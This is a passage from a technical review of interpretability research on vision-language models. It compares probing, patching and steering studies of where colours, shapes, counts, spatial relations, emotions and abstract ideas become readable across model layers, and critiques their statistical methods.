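The three models that Palacios and colleagues examined most closely go through the same changes in the same order, but at different depths. The numbers in brackets are relative depths.

| Event | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL2-8B | OneVision-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping five layers does most damage | around layer 8 (0.25) | around layer 12 (0.38) | around layer 16 (0.44) |
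| Label overlap peaks | layer 12 (0.38) | layer 16 (0.50) | layer 20 (0.56) |
| Linear probes level off | layer 14 (0.44) | layer 16 (0.50) | layer 20 (0.56) |
| Image and caption states match best | layers 6–13 | layers 8–13 | layers 16–22 |

In each model, the layers that do the most damage when skipped come about four layers before label overlap peaks. The delay is plausible because the answer state has to collect information from the image before its position can depend mainly on its class.

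Two more patterns also appear in other models. The content of an answer becomes readable before its final form does, as with the letters that Palacios and colleagues shuffled and the "yes" and "1" of Yu and Lee. Near the last layer, information becomes less readable or at least changes format, and this isn't specific to images. When Odonnat and colleagues probed nine language models from three families on text alone, the best layer for classifying texts was between 50 and 70 per cent of the way through the model, and never the last.

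Probe accuracy does not always peak in the middle layers. In the medical models of Zhu and colleagues, some curves are flat and others fall. In the model that *Beyond Language Modeling* describes, ImageNet probes on the language model's layers did slightly better than probes on the SigLIP 2 features it received, and they improved only a little with depth. If the encoder has already made object classes easy to decode, the language model can make them only a little easier to decode.

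Layer numbers don't carry over from one model family to another, and converting them to relative depth only partly helps. The reasoning stage that Yu and Lee describe ends at a relative depth of 0.47 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 in Qwen2-VL. A researcher who wants to study the middle layers of a new model should therefore first measure its layer profile, using the same prompt and token position as in the planned experiment.

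## Which attributes and relations can be read, and at what depth?

How early a probe can read a concept depends partly on how much of the picture the concept involves. Probes can usually decode a property of a single region, such as the colour of a mug or the presence of a pedestrian, in the image encoder. A relation between regions, such as which of two boxes an arrow points to, is harder to decode there and often becomes readable only in the language model, at the words of the question or in the answer state. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic pictures. The studies also probe different vectors, so some of the reported differences between concepts come from the methods.

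### Eleven properties of a diagram

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* makes the broadest comparison, using diagrams of five nodes with arrows (edges) between them. Each node has a letter, one of eight colours and one of five shapes. Each edge has a colour and is either solid or dashed. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B about 11 properties, most of which concern node A or the edge between A and B.

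| Property | Possible answers | Guessing (%) | Model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 8 colours | 12.5 | 95.5 |
| Shape of node A | 5 shapes | 20 | 78.4 |
| Arrows into node A | 0–4 | 20 | 53.7 |
| Arrows out of node A | 0–4 | 20 | 40.6 |
| Colour of edge AB | 8 colours | 12.5 | 80.6 |
| Style of edge AB | solid, dashed | 50 | 85.7 |
| Existence of edge AB | yes, no | 50 | 81.2 |
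| Direction of edge AB | forward, backward | 50 | 53.9 |
| Path from A to B through a third node | yes, no | 50 | 55.9 |
| Number of nodes with the letter A | 1–5 | 20 | 78.7 |
| Number of edges | 1–5 | 20 | 83.8 |

The model is good at colours but barely beats guessing on directions and paths.

At every layer of the encoder and the language model, the researchers trained one linear probe on the vectors of all image patches, so the same weights apply to a patch in an empty corner and a patch over node A. For the question, they trained a separate probe for each token at each layer. The training diagrams had random layouts. The test diagrams came in sets that shared one new layout, which let the researchers calculate accuracy for each patch and draw it as a map.

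### Reading a colour without finding the node

In pilot experiments, the probes for node colour reached 100 per cent accuracy on some patches without identifying node A. If the five nodes have independent random colours drawn from eight, a red patch belongs to node A one time in five, and when it belongs to another node, A is still red one time in eight. So A is red with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.3, and each of the other seven colours has a probability of 0.1. A probe that detects only the patch's colour is therefore most accurate when it predicts that colour for node A. Within a test set, node A always covers the same patches, so on those patches the prediction is always right.

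The researchers removed the shortcut by adding an equal number of training diagrams without the target, all with the extra label "target absent". For a red patch, the correct label is now "absent" half the time and "red" only 15 per cent of the time. A probe that detects only the patch's colour will predict "absent", which is wrong for every test diagram because they all contain node A. To score well, a probe must now detect both the colour and some sign that the node is A.

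### Nodes, edges and the words that name them

With the extra label, node A's properties and the two counts still became more decodable with depth in the encoder. The best patches for decoding node A's properties lay on and around the node, and their location shifted with it when the researchers put it on the other side of the picture. In the later layers, probes could decode the counts from nearly every patch, including blank background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, background patches were better than the node's own patches even for decoding node A's properties, so a study that probed only the object would have underestimated how decodable those properties were in that model.

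Probe accuracy for edge properties stayed near chance throughout the encoder. The encoder must have kept some edge information, since the model named the colour of the edge correctly 80.6 per cent of the time. A patch halfway along an edge shows its colour, but the probe can succeed only if the same patch's vector also encodes which two nodes the edge joins. The language model, unlike a probe on one patch, can combine that information from several patches.

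In the language model, probe accuracy at the visual tokens hardly changed from the first layer to the last. Among the question's tokens, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words that name the target node or edge. The question's tokens seem to collect information about the target once the question names it. Probes could already read the two counts fairly well at the question's first word.

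When the researchers repeated the study on flowcharts, the probes could read all the edge properties in the encoder as well. The researchers suggest that higher resolution, text labels and more varied layouts may explain this. The task was also narrower, because every question about an edge concerned the nodes "Return True" and "End", and each edge property was tested only on many variants of one flowchart.

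### Is the best of several hundred patches better than chance?

The layer profiles for the image show the accuracy of the best patch at each layer. The paper counts a property as decodable if this accuracy exceeds 1/K for K possible answers, which is the accuracy expected from guessing on a single patch. The paper does not correct this threshold for choosing the best of many patches.

Picking the best patch inflates the score, just as picking the best layer does. Suppose a probe detects that the target is present but guesses the edge's direction. With 200 test diagrams and a property with two values, the best of 300 independent patches would score about 60 per cent on average instead of 50. With 800 diagrams and eight values, it would score about 16 per cent instead of 12.5. The true inflation is smaller because neighbouring patches are correlated.

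The paper picks the best patch within each test set and then averages over the sets, which makes the inflated score more stable but doesn't lower it. With ten sets, averaging first and then picking the best patch would lower the expected maximum for the two-valued property from 60 to about 53 per cent.

The "target absent" label has the opposite effect, because the probe is wrong whenever it predicts that label on a test diagram. If a guessing probe predicts it for a fifth of the diagrams, its expected accuracy is 40 per cent, and the best of 300 patches reaches about 50 per cent. The two effects may roughly cancel, but only a control with shuffled labels would show whether they do. Without one, an accuracy slightly above 50 per cent for an edge property is hardly evidence that the property can be read in the encoder. Luck can't explain the results for node A, because its best patches change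 with the node's position in the picture.

### Replacing the readable patches

The researchers tested whether the model uses the readable patches by removing the information in them (an ablation). They replaced the hidden states of all patches on which the probe beat the threshold with an average over all images and positions. They then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after replacing the same number of random patches. The table gives the difference in points for five of the properties.

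| Property | Encoder, layer 14 | Encoder, layer 27 | Language model, layer 0 | Language model, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | −46.7 | −55.7 | −52.0 | −10.4 |
| Arrows into node A | −24.0 | −17.5 | −19.7 | −3.9 |
| Colour of edge AB | −4.8 | −32.9 | −28.8 | −30.7 |
| Number of nodes with the letter A | −24.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Direction of edge AB | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

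Replacing the patches at layer 0 of the language model caused a large drop for shape, even though Qwen3-VL also adds image features at later layers. This fits the finding of Du and colleagues that the model's answers depend mainly on the main entry point. By layer 18, the drop for shape was much smaller, presumably because most of the necessary information had already reached the question's tokens, but the drop for edge colour was still 30.7 points. At layer 35, replacing the patches had almost no effect on any property.

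A large drop doesn't prove that the model uses the same information as the probe. Replacing a patch removes everything in it, including the letter, and a model that can't find node A can't name its shape. For edge direction, the lack of a drop is uninformative because the model starts at 53.9 per cent, less than four points above chance.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence about direction. When the researchers trained only the language model on diagrams and kept the encoder frozen, accuracy on edge direction rose from 53.9 to 70.8 per cent, so the encoder's output must have contained some information about direction. Accuracy on paths rose only from 55.9 to 59.1 per cent, and to 68.0 per cent when they also trained the encoder. The low accuracy before fine-tuning may come partly from the training data. The researchers searched LLaVA-1.5's training texts and found that only 0.1 per cent of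 the instruction-tuning samples describe an arrow's direction.

### Presence, position and direction in traffic

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, probed six models small enough to run on a car's hardware. With the driving simulator CARLA, they made sets of images that differ in a single concept:

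- whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is present
- how many there are, from 0 to 4
- which of a truck's indicators is lit, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on
- which way a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving

The object is 5 to 50 metres from the camera, and the test images come from a virtual town not in the training data. In the encoder, the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches. In the language model, they gave the probe both the average of the visual tokens and the answer state. Their scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy.

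At distances up to 20 metres, probes decoded presence almost perfectly by the middle to late encoder layers. For the truck's indicators, scores stayed near zero in the encoder and then jumped from about 10 to about 90 within one or two middle layers of the language model, though only at short distances. Scores for counts rose more gradually. In Ovis2.5-2B at 10 metres, the score for the number of pedestrians rose from 67.6 at layer 12 of the language model to about 87.8 at layer 16. With 100 test images for a two-way choice, a score near chance has a standard error of about 10 points, so small differences between layers could be noise, but the jump for the indicators is far larger than this error.

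The jump may only mark the depth at which the answer reaches the last position, rather than a change in the visual tokens, because the probe's input in the language model includes the answer state. Probing the visual tokens and the answer state separately at every layer would show which explanation is right.

The averaging also discards most of the layout. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the encoder's score for the indicators at 5 metres reached about 85 in Ovis2.5 and 73 in Qwen3-VL-2B. With two averages, a probe can identify the side by checking which average contains the light. The encoder has evidently preserved the layout, but it may not explicitly represent "left" and "right".

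Scores fell with distance, and the paper attributes this mainly to the encoder. Averaging could cause much of the drop, since at 30 metres a pedestrian fills only 0.2 per cent of the picture and a barrel 0.07 per cent. In Ovis2.5, the score for a pedestrian's presence at 50 metres rose by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model, so the encoder's output must have contained information that the average hid.

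Direction of movement was the hardest concept to decode. A pedestrian's direction was poorly decodable from the overall average in both networks. With separate averages for left and right, the direction of a nearby bicycle was clearly readable in the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but the language models didn't represent it the way they did the indicators. The diagram study found a similar pattern for arrows, with the encoder retaining some information about direction and the language model making little use of it. The three models trained for spatial reasoning or driving had broadly the same profiles as the others, so that training didn't help much.

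These results could be specific to the simulator, but that seems unlikely for presence, because probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres also detected pedestrians in real photographs with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy.

### Counting up to nine

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested counting on simple images of one to nine identical shapes on a black background. In most of the five vision-language models they probed, a linear probe could count the shapes from the average of the encoder's vectors. The exception was PaliGemma 2, for which the encoder probe reached only 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, while probes in the language model reached up to 99 per cent.

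An average can make a number readable even if no part of the network has counted anything. Suppose a direction w gives a score of c on every patch that shows part of a shape and 0 on every other patch. If there are k shapes and each covers m of the N patches, the average h̄ has the score

w·h̄ = kmc/N,

which rises in equal steps with k. The encoder only has to represent that there is a shape at each place, and the averaging does the addition. In these pictures, the amount of coloured area is enough to give the answer away. Alghisi and colleagues also asked the models to count among distractors, such as red stars among magenta circles, but they ran the layer-wise probes only on pictures without distractors. The counts that Theodoridis and colleagues decoded from the encoder have the same weakness.

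A count read from the answer state at the last position is better evidence than one read from the average over patches, because the answer state is not itself such an average. In the lower layers of the language model, probes on the last position were less accurate than probes on the average, but they caught up in the higher layers. At the last layer, the last-position probes were almost perfect, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers were about 30 points less accurate.

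This gap might be partly an artefact. Each arrangement of shapes appears in 24 versions with different shapes and colours, and the training and test data may both include versions of the same arrangement. In a second experiment, Alghisi and colleagues retrained only the output layer of each model, using other combinations of shape and colour in other positions. Accuracy on the original pictures rose by 14 to 21 points. Overlap between the training and test data can't explain this gain, so the last hidden state must have contained information about the number that the original output layer used badly. On photographs, retraining the output layer added only 3 to 8 points.

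### Connecting a colour to a place

To answer "What colour is the square on the left?", a model has to connect a colour with a position. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied this connection using patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose the first picture shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and the correct answer is red. The second picture has other colours, and the correct answer is black, the colour of its third square. The researchers copied the answer state of the second run into the first run at a single layer. If the copied state contains the position "third", the model should answer "blue", the colour of the third square in the first picture. If it contains the colour, the model should answer "black".

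In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying at layers 0 to 19 left the answer red. Copying at layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, and copying at layer 23 or later changed it to black. The answer state thus contains the position of the right square before it contains the colour. Results from four other models were consistent with this. Yu and Lee concluded that the last eight of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers prepare the output. For this task, those layers evidently also look up the colour.

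Cui and colleagues traced information about object position back to the visual tokens. They trained linear probes on the connector's output tokens for the objects in 90 pictures, to predict whether each object was first, second or third in its row or column. The probes were almost perfect on 30 new pictures. They also gave consistent predictions for the background, in strips that lined up with the objects.

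But the strips are ambiguous because the three objects in the synthetic pictures always have the same spacing. A probe could succeed by reading each patch's own coordinates, and this would produce the same strips. The paper links the pattern to the way the encoder represents a patch's position. The probes alone therefore don't show that a background token represents the order of the objects rather than its own place in the picture.

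Cui and colleagues conclude from further interventions that the layout from the encoder is the main source of position information. The middle layers of the language model add a weaker signal of their own at the objects' tokens, which helps when the encoder's signal is damaged or missing. Strengthening the encoder's signal in all visual tokens corrected up to 55 per cent of the wrong answers about spatial relations in photographs, which is good evidence that the signal affects answers. This agrees with the traffic study, in which the encoder preserved a layout that the language model only later turned into "left" or "right".

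### Colours and relations in captions

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, report a much sharper contrast between colours and spatial relations, but they probed text rather than images. They generated captions, typically five sentences long, from annotated photographs, then made a second version of each with one object's colour or one relation changed, for example "on" to "beneath". They trained linear probes on the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces at the end of each original caption. They tested the probes on changed captions for other photographs, where the correct prediction is the new colour or relation. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on word counts, which ignore word order.

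| Concept | Guessing (%) | CLIP's last layer (%) | Word counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (12 classes) | 8.3 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Spatial relation (16 classes) | 6.3 | 13.3 | 43.5 |

Colour was barely decodable until layer 10 of 12 and then rose almost to the level of the word counts. Relations stayed far below that level in every layer, peaking at about 16 per cent in layer 4. A nonlinear probe on the last layer did only slightly better.

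A probe identified the relation almost perfectly at the position of the relation word, as expected, since the word itself is there. The loss occurs when the encoder summarises the caption in one vector, and is partly due to the length of the captions. With a single sentence, CLIP retained 52 per cent of the word-count probe's advantage over guessing for relations and 98 per cent for colours. With full captions, it retained about a fifth for relations. The vector also contains little information about which object has which role in the relation. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in a sentence, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a probe distinguished the original from the swapped version only 57.4 per cent of the time.

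This loss does not necessarily affect vision-language models like LLaVA, which take only the image encoder from CLIP and process the question with their own language model. When Garg and Shani gave the captions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe at the last position read both colours and relations poorly, with no clear difference between them.

### Why the rankings disagree

In the CLEVR experiment, colour was the most readable attribute. Colour is also the attribute that Qwen3-VL-8B identifies most accurately in diagrams, even after correction for guessing. The model achieves 95 per cent of the possible gain over chance on node colour and 73 per cent on node shape.

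*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025), a course project at ETH Zurich, reports the opposite ranking. When Qwen3-VL-4B was shown pictures of two to five simple shapes, the probes detected shapes more reliably than colours. They were also poor at rejecting combinations of the two that the picture didn't contain. The model's own answers, however, were 96.8 per cent correct for colour, 80.6 per cent for shape and 99.5 per cent for the two together, as in "Does this image have a green square?"

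The input to these probes probably explains the difference. Ravi Shankar Geetha and colleagues trained them on attention maps, averaged over each layer's attention heads, instead of hidden states. An attention map records how much weight each position receives. A red circle and a blue circle of the same size can receive the same weights, while a circle and a long rectangle cover different patches. A map can therefore reveal shape but almost nothing about colour, which the model passes on through the hidden states. The probes also did better when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no", a pattern that a tendency to predict "yes" would produce. These results are therefore weak evidence about how the model represents either attribute.

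The two studies of arrows also differ in how accurately the models answered. In the course project, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the correct arrow direction 92.1 per cent of the time, while the larger Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 53.9 per cent of the time in the diagram study. The course project asked an easier question, such as where the arrow between a cyan circle and an orange rectangle points. The diagram study asked whether the edge between nodes A and B runs "forward" or "backward", so the model also had to infer that "forward" means from A to B. Some of its errors may therefore come from misinterpreting the question rather than the arrow. In the course project, the probes for arrow direction were close to chance at every layer although the model usually answered correctly, which again suggests that averaged attention maps omit much of what the model uses.

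The table lists the depth for each concept together with the place that the researchers examined.

| Concept | Model | Place examined | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a node | Qwen3-VL-8B | Single patches | Improves through the encoder |
| Number of nodes or edges | Qwen3-VL-8B | Single patches | Later encoder layers, at nearly all patches |
| Colour, style, existence and direction of an edge | Qwen3-VL-8B | Single patches and question tokens | Near chance in the encoder; rises at the words that name the target |
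| Presence of a pedestrian or barrel | Six small models | Average of all patches | Middle to late encoder layers, up to 20 metres |
| Which indicator is lit | Six small models | Average of visual tokens plus answer state | Middle language-model layers, at short distances |
| Direction of a bicycle | Ovis2.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B | Separate left and right averages | Encoder, at short distances |
| Number of shapes, 1–9 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Encoder average; answer state | Encoder output; almost perfect at the last language-model layer |
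| Number of shapes, 1–9 | PaliGemma 2 10B | Encoder average; language-model states | 51% in the encoder, up to 99% in the language model |
| Position of an object in a row | Qwen2-VL-7B | Visual tokens; answer state (by patching) | Connector output; language-model layers 20–22 |
| Colour of the object in question | Qwen2-VL-7B | Answer state (by patching) | Language-model layers 23–27 |
| Colour in a caption | CLIP text encoder | End of the caption | Last two of 12 layers |
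| Spatial relation in a caption | CLIP text encoder | End of the caption | Below the word-count baseline at every layer |

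## Are objects, styles, emotions and abstract ideas represented in different layers?

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of concept in six vision-language models: objects such as fish, styles such as oil painting, emotions such as sadness, and abstract ideas such as justice. They conclude that models represent objects in a few layers and abstract ideas across the whole network. Their results show a difference between objects and the other three kinds, but it is large in only one of their three measures. The difference also concerns the layers where one can influence the model, which may not be the layers that store the concept.

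Despite the word "probing" in its title, the paper used steering and trained no classifiers. The researchers computed a direction for each concept, added it to the hidden states at one layer at a time, and checked whether the concept appeared in the model's description of a picture.

### A direction from two averages

To find the direction for a concept c, Deng and colleagues took N = 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and recorded the answer state for each image at every layer. The direction at layer ℓ is the mean difference

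v_c(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [h⁺ᵢ(ℓ) − h⁻ᵢ(ℓ)],

where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the answer states for the two images of pair i. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v_c is the step from the average state without the concept to the average state with it.

A proof by Nora Belrose, which the paper reproduces, gives a mathematical reason to prefer this direction. If δ is the true difference between the two averages, then w·δ is positive for every linear readout w·h + b that predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Adding δ therefore raises the score of every such readout, whichever one the model uses. Any direction that doesn't point the same way as δ lowers the score of at least one such readout. The guarantee holds only if the later layers read the concept linearly, and it doesn't cover the size of the effect.

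The mean difference captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of images, so it isolates a concept only to the extent that the sets otherwise match. For objects, the pairs came from instruction-based image-editing datasets and showed a photograph before and after one object was removed. For styles, they showed the same scene before and after it was redrawn in one of 22 styles. Emotions and abstract ideas had no true pairs. Deng and colleagues contrasted photographs for seven emotions with different photographs labelled "contentment", and stock photographs for 20 abstract ideas with photographs of their antonyms, such as peace with war. If the peace photographs contain doves and the war photographs contain soldiers, the direction for peace partly represents the difference between those objects rather than the abstract idea.

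The prompts also differed. For objects, the models had to describe the image concisely, and for the other three categories they had to describe its style, emotional atmosphere or "deep meaning". A prompt about emotional atmosphere already makes an emotion word likely, so it is easier to push the model towards a particular one.

### Steering one layer at a time

In a new run, Deng and colleagues added a concept's direction at a single layer, replacing h(ℓ) with h(ℓ) + αv_c(ℓ), where α = 1. In one case, the model described a table with fruit and a glass of water without the added direction. When they added the direction for "fish", it described a glass "containing what appears to be a fish".

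Three metrics measured the effect. The success rate is the share of descriptions in which GPT-4o found the concept. Semantic similarity is how close the description is to the concept in meaning, as measured by a separate text model. The logit boost is e^(steered score)/e^(original score) for the concept's word, where the scores are the model's outputs before the softmax.

To summarise how an effect is spread over layers, they used 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from incomes. For effects x₁, …, x_n at n layers with mean x̄, the usual formula gives

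spread = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

If four layers have effects of (1, 0, 0, 0), the double sum is 6 and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8, so the spread is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. If all four effects are equal, the double sum is 0 and the spread is 1.

The table gives averages over the six models. Peak success is the success rate at the best layer.

| Kind of concept | Peak success | Spread of success | Spread of similarity | Spread of logit boost |
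|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Styles | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Abstract ideas | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

Some of the published spread values are lower than the usual formula allows. If effects are non-negative, the minimum spread is 1/n, which occurs when only one of n layers has an effect. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so its minimum is 0.029, but the paper reports 0.012 for objects. Deng and colleagues may have rescaled the coefficient or included negative effects. The values are therefore better for ranking concepts than for estimating how many layers are involved.

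### The depth patterns in Gemma 3

For each test sample, Deng and colleagues also recorded the layer at which steering produced the highest semantic similarity, then counted how many samples peaked at each layer. In Gemma 3, emotions peaked mostly in the middle layers and abstract ideas mostly in the late ones. Styles were spread most evenly across the layers, and objects had two peaks, at layers 19 and 33. The 4B and 27B versions had similar patterns, but other model families differed considerably, so the tendency of abstract ideas to peak in late layers is a finding about Gemma 3 rather than vision-language models in general.

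These counts fit poorly with the account that objects are localised and abstract ideas are distributed. Objects have the lowest spread of success across layers but two separate peaks, while abstract ideas have the highest spread but peaks that cluster near the final layers. Spread and peak location measure different things, so a concept can have a moderate effect at every layer and still reach its maximum late in most samples.

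To explain the two peaks, Deng and colleagues split the objects into those that peaked at layer 19 and those that peaked at layer 33. The first group's average similarity curve was higher at layer 19 and then declined, while the second group's kept rising. The objects' names and directions did not separate the groups. Deng and colleagues infer that the model discards some objects after recognising them and keeps refining others, and they rule out noise as an explanation.

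Grouping samples by the layer where they peak guarantees much of this difference. Even if every sample had the same true curve plus random noise, each group would on average be higher than the other at the layer it was selected for, 19 or 33. A fair test would assign the objects to groups using half of the samples and compare the curves on the other half.

### Are objects localised and abstract ideas distributed?

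The spread in success rate is below 0.1 for objects in all six models and at least 0.299 for abstract ideas. But styles and emotions also have high spreads, and in Qwen3-VL-8B the spread is much higher for emotions (0.525) than for abstract ideas (0.299). The success rates therefore separate objects from the other three categories, but they don't order all four from concrete to abstract.

The other two measures hardly distinguish the categories. Measured by similarity, the effects of all four categories are concentrated in a few layers, while measured by logit boost they are spread almost evenly. The gap between objects and abstract ideas is 0.358 for success but only 0.014 for similarity and 0.010 for logit boost. The near-even spread of the boosts is puzzling because Deng and colleagues describe them as growing exponentially with depth. A few layers should dominate unless the researchers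 computed the index from logarithms.

Part of the difference in success rates may come from how the judge scored descriptions. Its instructions were to count a steered description as a success if it kept a concept that the unsteered description already contained. A description of an image's deep meaning could easily mention hope or strength without steering, whereas a description of a fruit bowl won't mention a fish. Concepts that were already present raise the success rate by the same amount at every layer.

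Suppose steering works at only one of four layers for both objects and abstract ideas. For objects, the success rates are (0, 0, 0.6, 0), and the spread is 0.25. For abstract ideas, 5 per cent of descriptions contain the idea without steering, and steering adds 0.2 at the third layer. The rates are then (0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05), and the spread is 0.625. The difference comes from the success rate without steering, and subtracting that rate before computing the spread would remove it.

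The example also shows why weak effects tend to look evenly spread, since a small constant makes up a larger share of a weak effect. Among styles, models with lower peak success almost always have a higher spread (rank correlation −0.94). But abstract ideas show no such trend, and emotions combine the highest success with a high spread, so weakness can't be the whole explanation.

Deng and colleagues also argue that larger models concentrate objects, styles and emotions in a narrower range of layers and use their extra layers to spread out abstract ideas. From Qwen3-VL-8B to 32B, the spread changes as predicted for all four kinds of concept. From Gemma 3 4B to 27B, contrary to this claim, the spread rises from 0.012 to 0.099 for objects and rises slightly for emotions. Abstract ideas become more spread out in both families, but in Qwen3-VL their peak success falls from 0.174 to 0.160. This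 fall is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that larger models grasp complex ideas better because of their added layers.

The method may also suit some concepts better than others. In *Through the LENS* (2026), human raters scored steered descriptions for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. Steering with mean differences had a median combined score of 0.30, compared with 1.64 for the best method and 1.43 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Steering may therefore work poorly for abstract ideas because the directions are poor, rather than because the model doesn't represent those ideas.

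### Subtracting a concept

If adding a direction makes a model mention an object, subtracting it might stop the model from mentioning an object that is in the picture. Deng and colleagues tested this by replacing h(ℓ) with h(ℓ) − αv_c(ℓ) for pictures that contained the object. The model mentioned the object much less often, especially when they subtracted the direction in deeper layers, yet the logit boost for the object's name rose to between one million and one hundred million.

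They interpret the rise as compensation. In their view, when the hidden state no longer contains the concept, the model uses cross-attention to attend more strongly to the image, which still provides evidence of the object. But the six models place visual tokens in the text sequence and have no separate cross-attention layers. Ordinary attention could play the same role, though the experiment didn't measure it.

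A simpler explanation is that the scores of many words rose together. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a word's score can rise while its probability falls. Suppose "cat" scores 5 and "dog" scores 4, which gives "cat" a probability of 73 per cent if these are the only options. If the intervention changes the scores to 20 and 25, the boost for "cat" is e¹⁵, or about 3 million, but its probability falls to 0.7 per cent. The boost is evidently a poor guide to what a model will write, since a tiny boost can also accompany successful interventions. For abstract ideas in Gemma 3 4B, the boost peaked at 0.000092 and the success rate at 30.4 per cent.

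The drop in mentions is better evidence that the model uses the direction, but the paper reports no control in which a random vector of the same length is subtracted. Xing, Liu and colleagues included such a control in a similar experiment in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026). They removed the part of Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens that lay along its directions for six emotions. Accuracy at recognising emotions in one set of photographs of faces fell from 99.3 to 81.4 per cent, but only to 98.8 per cent when they removed the same number of random directions instead. The emotion directions therefore contribute to recognition, but the model still recognises the emotion in most of the photographs when they are removed at that layer.

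Deng and colleagues ran a second check on their directions. They divided the change in a word's score that steering causes by the change that the real concept in the image causes, and found ratios of 0.78 to 0.98. At the last layer a ratio close to 1 is inevitable. Apart from a final normalisation, the score there is u·h for a fixed vector u, and adding v_c to N states changes the total by

N u·v_c = Σᵢ u·(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

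which is exactly the change due to the real concept. The ratio is informative only for earlier layers, and the paper gives one value per model and category without naming the layer.

In a final experiment, Deng and colleagues derived a direction from geometry problems with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines that help to solve them. Adding this direction raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect". The best model's accuracy improved by only 1.6 per cent. They conclude that models perceive the lines without treating them as steps towards a solution. However, the direction came from drawings that already contained the lines, so it may only represent finished diagrams.

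### Other evidence on emotions and concreteness

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, used better-matched images of emotions. They neutralised the emotion in each photograph with an image generator while keeping the rest of the content. Steering the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-4B changed the emotional tone of its answers mainly at layers 16 to 22, and most at layer 19. This agrees with the middle-layer peak in Gemma 3.

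They also patched hidden states from the run with the emotional image into the run with the neutral one. The largest effect came from patching the visual tokens in layers 0 to 7, the question's tokens in layers 8 to 18, and the last position from layer 19 on. Intervening on an emotion in early layers can thus influence the answer if it is done at the right position. Deng and colleagues took their directions only from the last position, where little of this information may have arrived.

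Xing and colleagues added emotion directions to the visual tokens of three models. The effect was strongest at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50 and weak near the output. They warn against treating this as a ranking of layers, because they scaled each direction to the typical size of the hidden states at its layer, and a different scaling could change the order. The effect also varied by emotion. Steering made Qwen3-VL-8B answer "disgust" for under 1 per cent of the photographs tested, compared with 14 to 60 per cent for the other five emotions.

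In several models, emotion steering therefore works best around the middle layers. This is limited evidence that different kinds of concept are represented in different layers, because neither study steered towards objects or abstract ideas, and the middle layers may be the best place to steer towards almost anything.

There is less evidence on abstract ideas. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that the progression from colours to objects in image encoders continues in CLIP's late layers, which represent the meaning of whole scenes. We would expect this order if abstract ideas depend on objects, but scenes are visible, so the finding is not direct evidence about abstract ideas.

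In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) used text-only prompts to compare Llama models trained with and without images. Training with images improved accuracy most on questions with concrete words. It also made words of similar concreteness cluster more tightly in the last layer. The paper describes this clustering effect as largest for the most concrete words, but its figures show a slightly larger change for the most abstract ones (in the smaller models, 0.87 to 0.75 for abstract words and 0.76 to 0.66 for concrete words). The results agree with Deng and colleagues' finding that concreteness matters, but the study doesn't test whether concrete and abstract words are represented in different layers.

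### Is the best layer for steering where the concept is stored?

The claim that objects are localised assumes that a concept is easiest to influence where the model stores it. Research on text models gave reason to doubt this. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete, such as the country in which a city lies. To locate a fact, they added noise to the input, restored the original hidden states in a few layers, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers where the fact seemed to be stored.

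Knowing where a fact was located barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the success of the edits, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits worked well at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have contributed. They conclude only that where information is carried and where one can best change it are different questions, not that locating facts is pointless.

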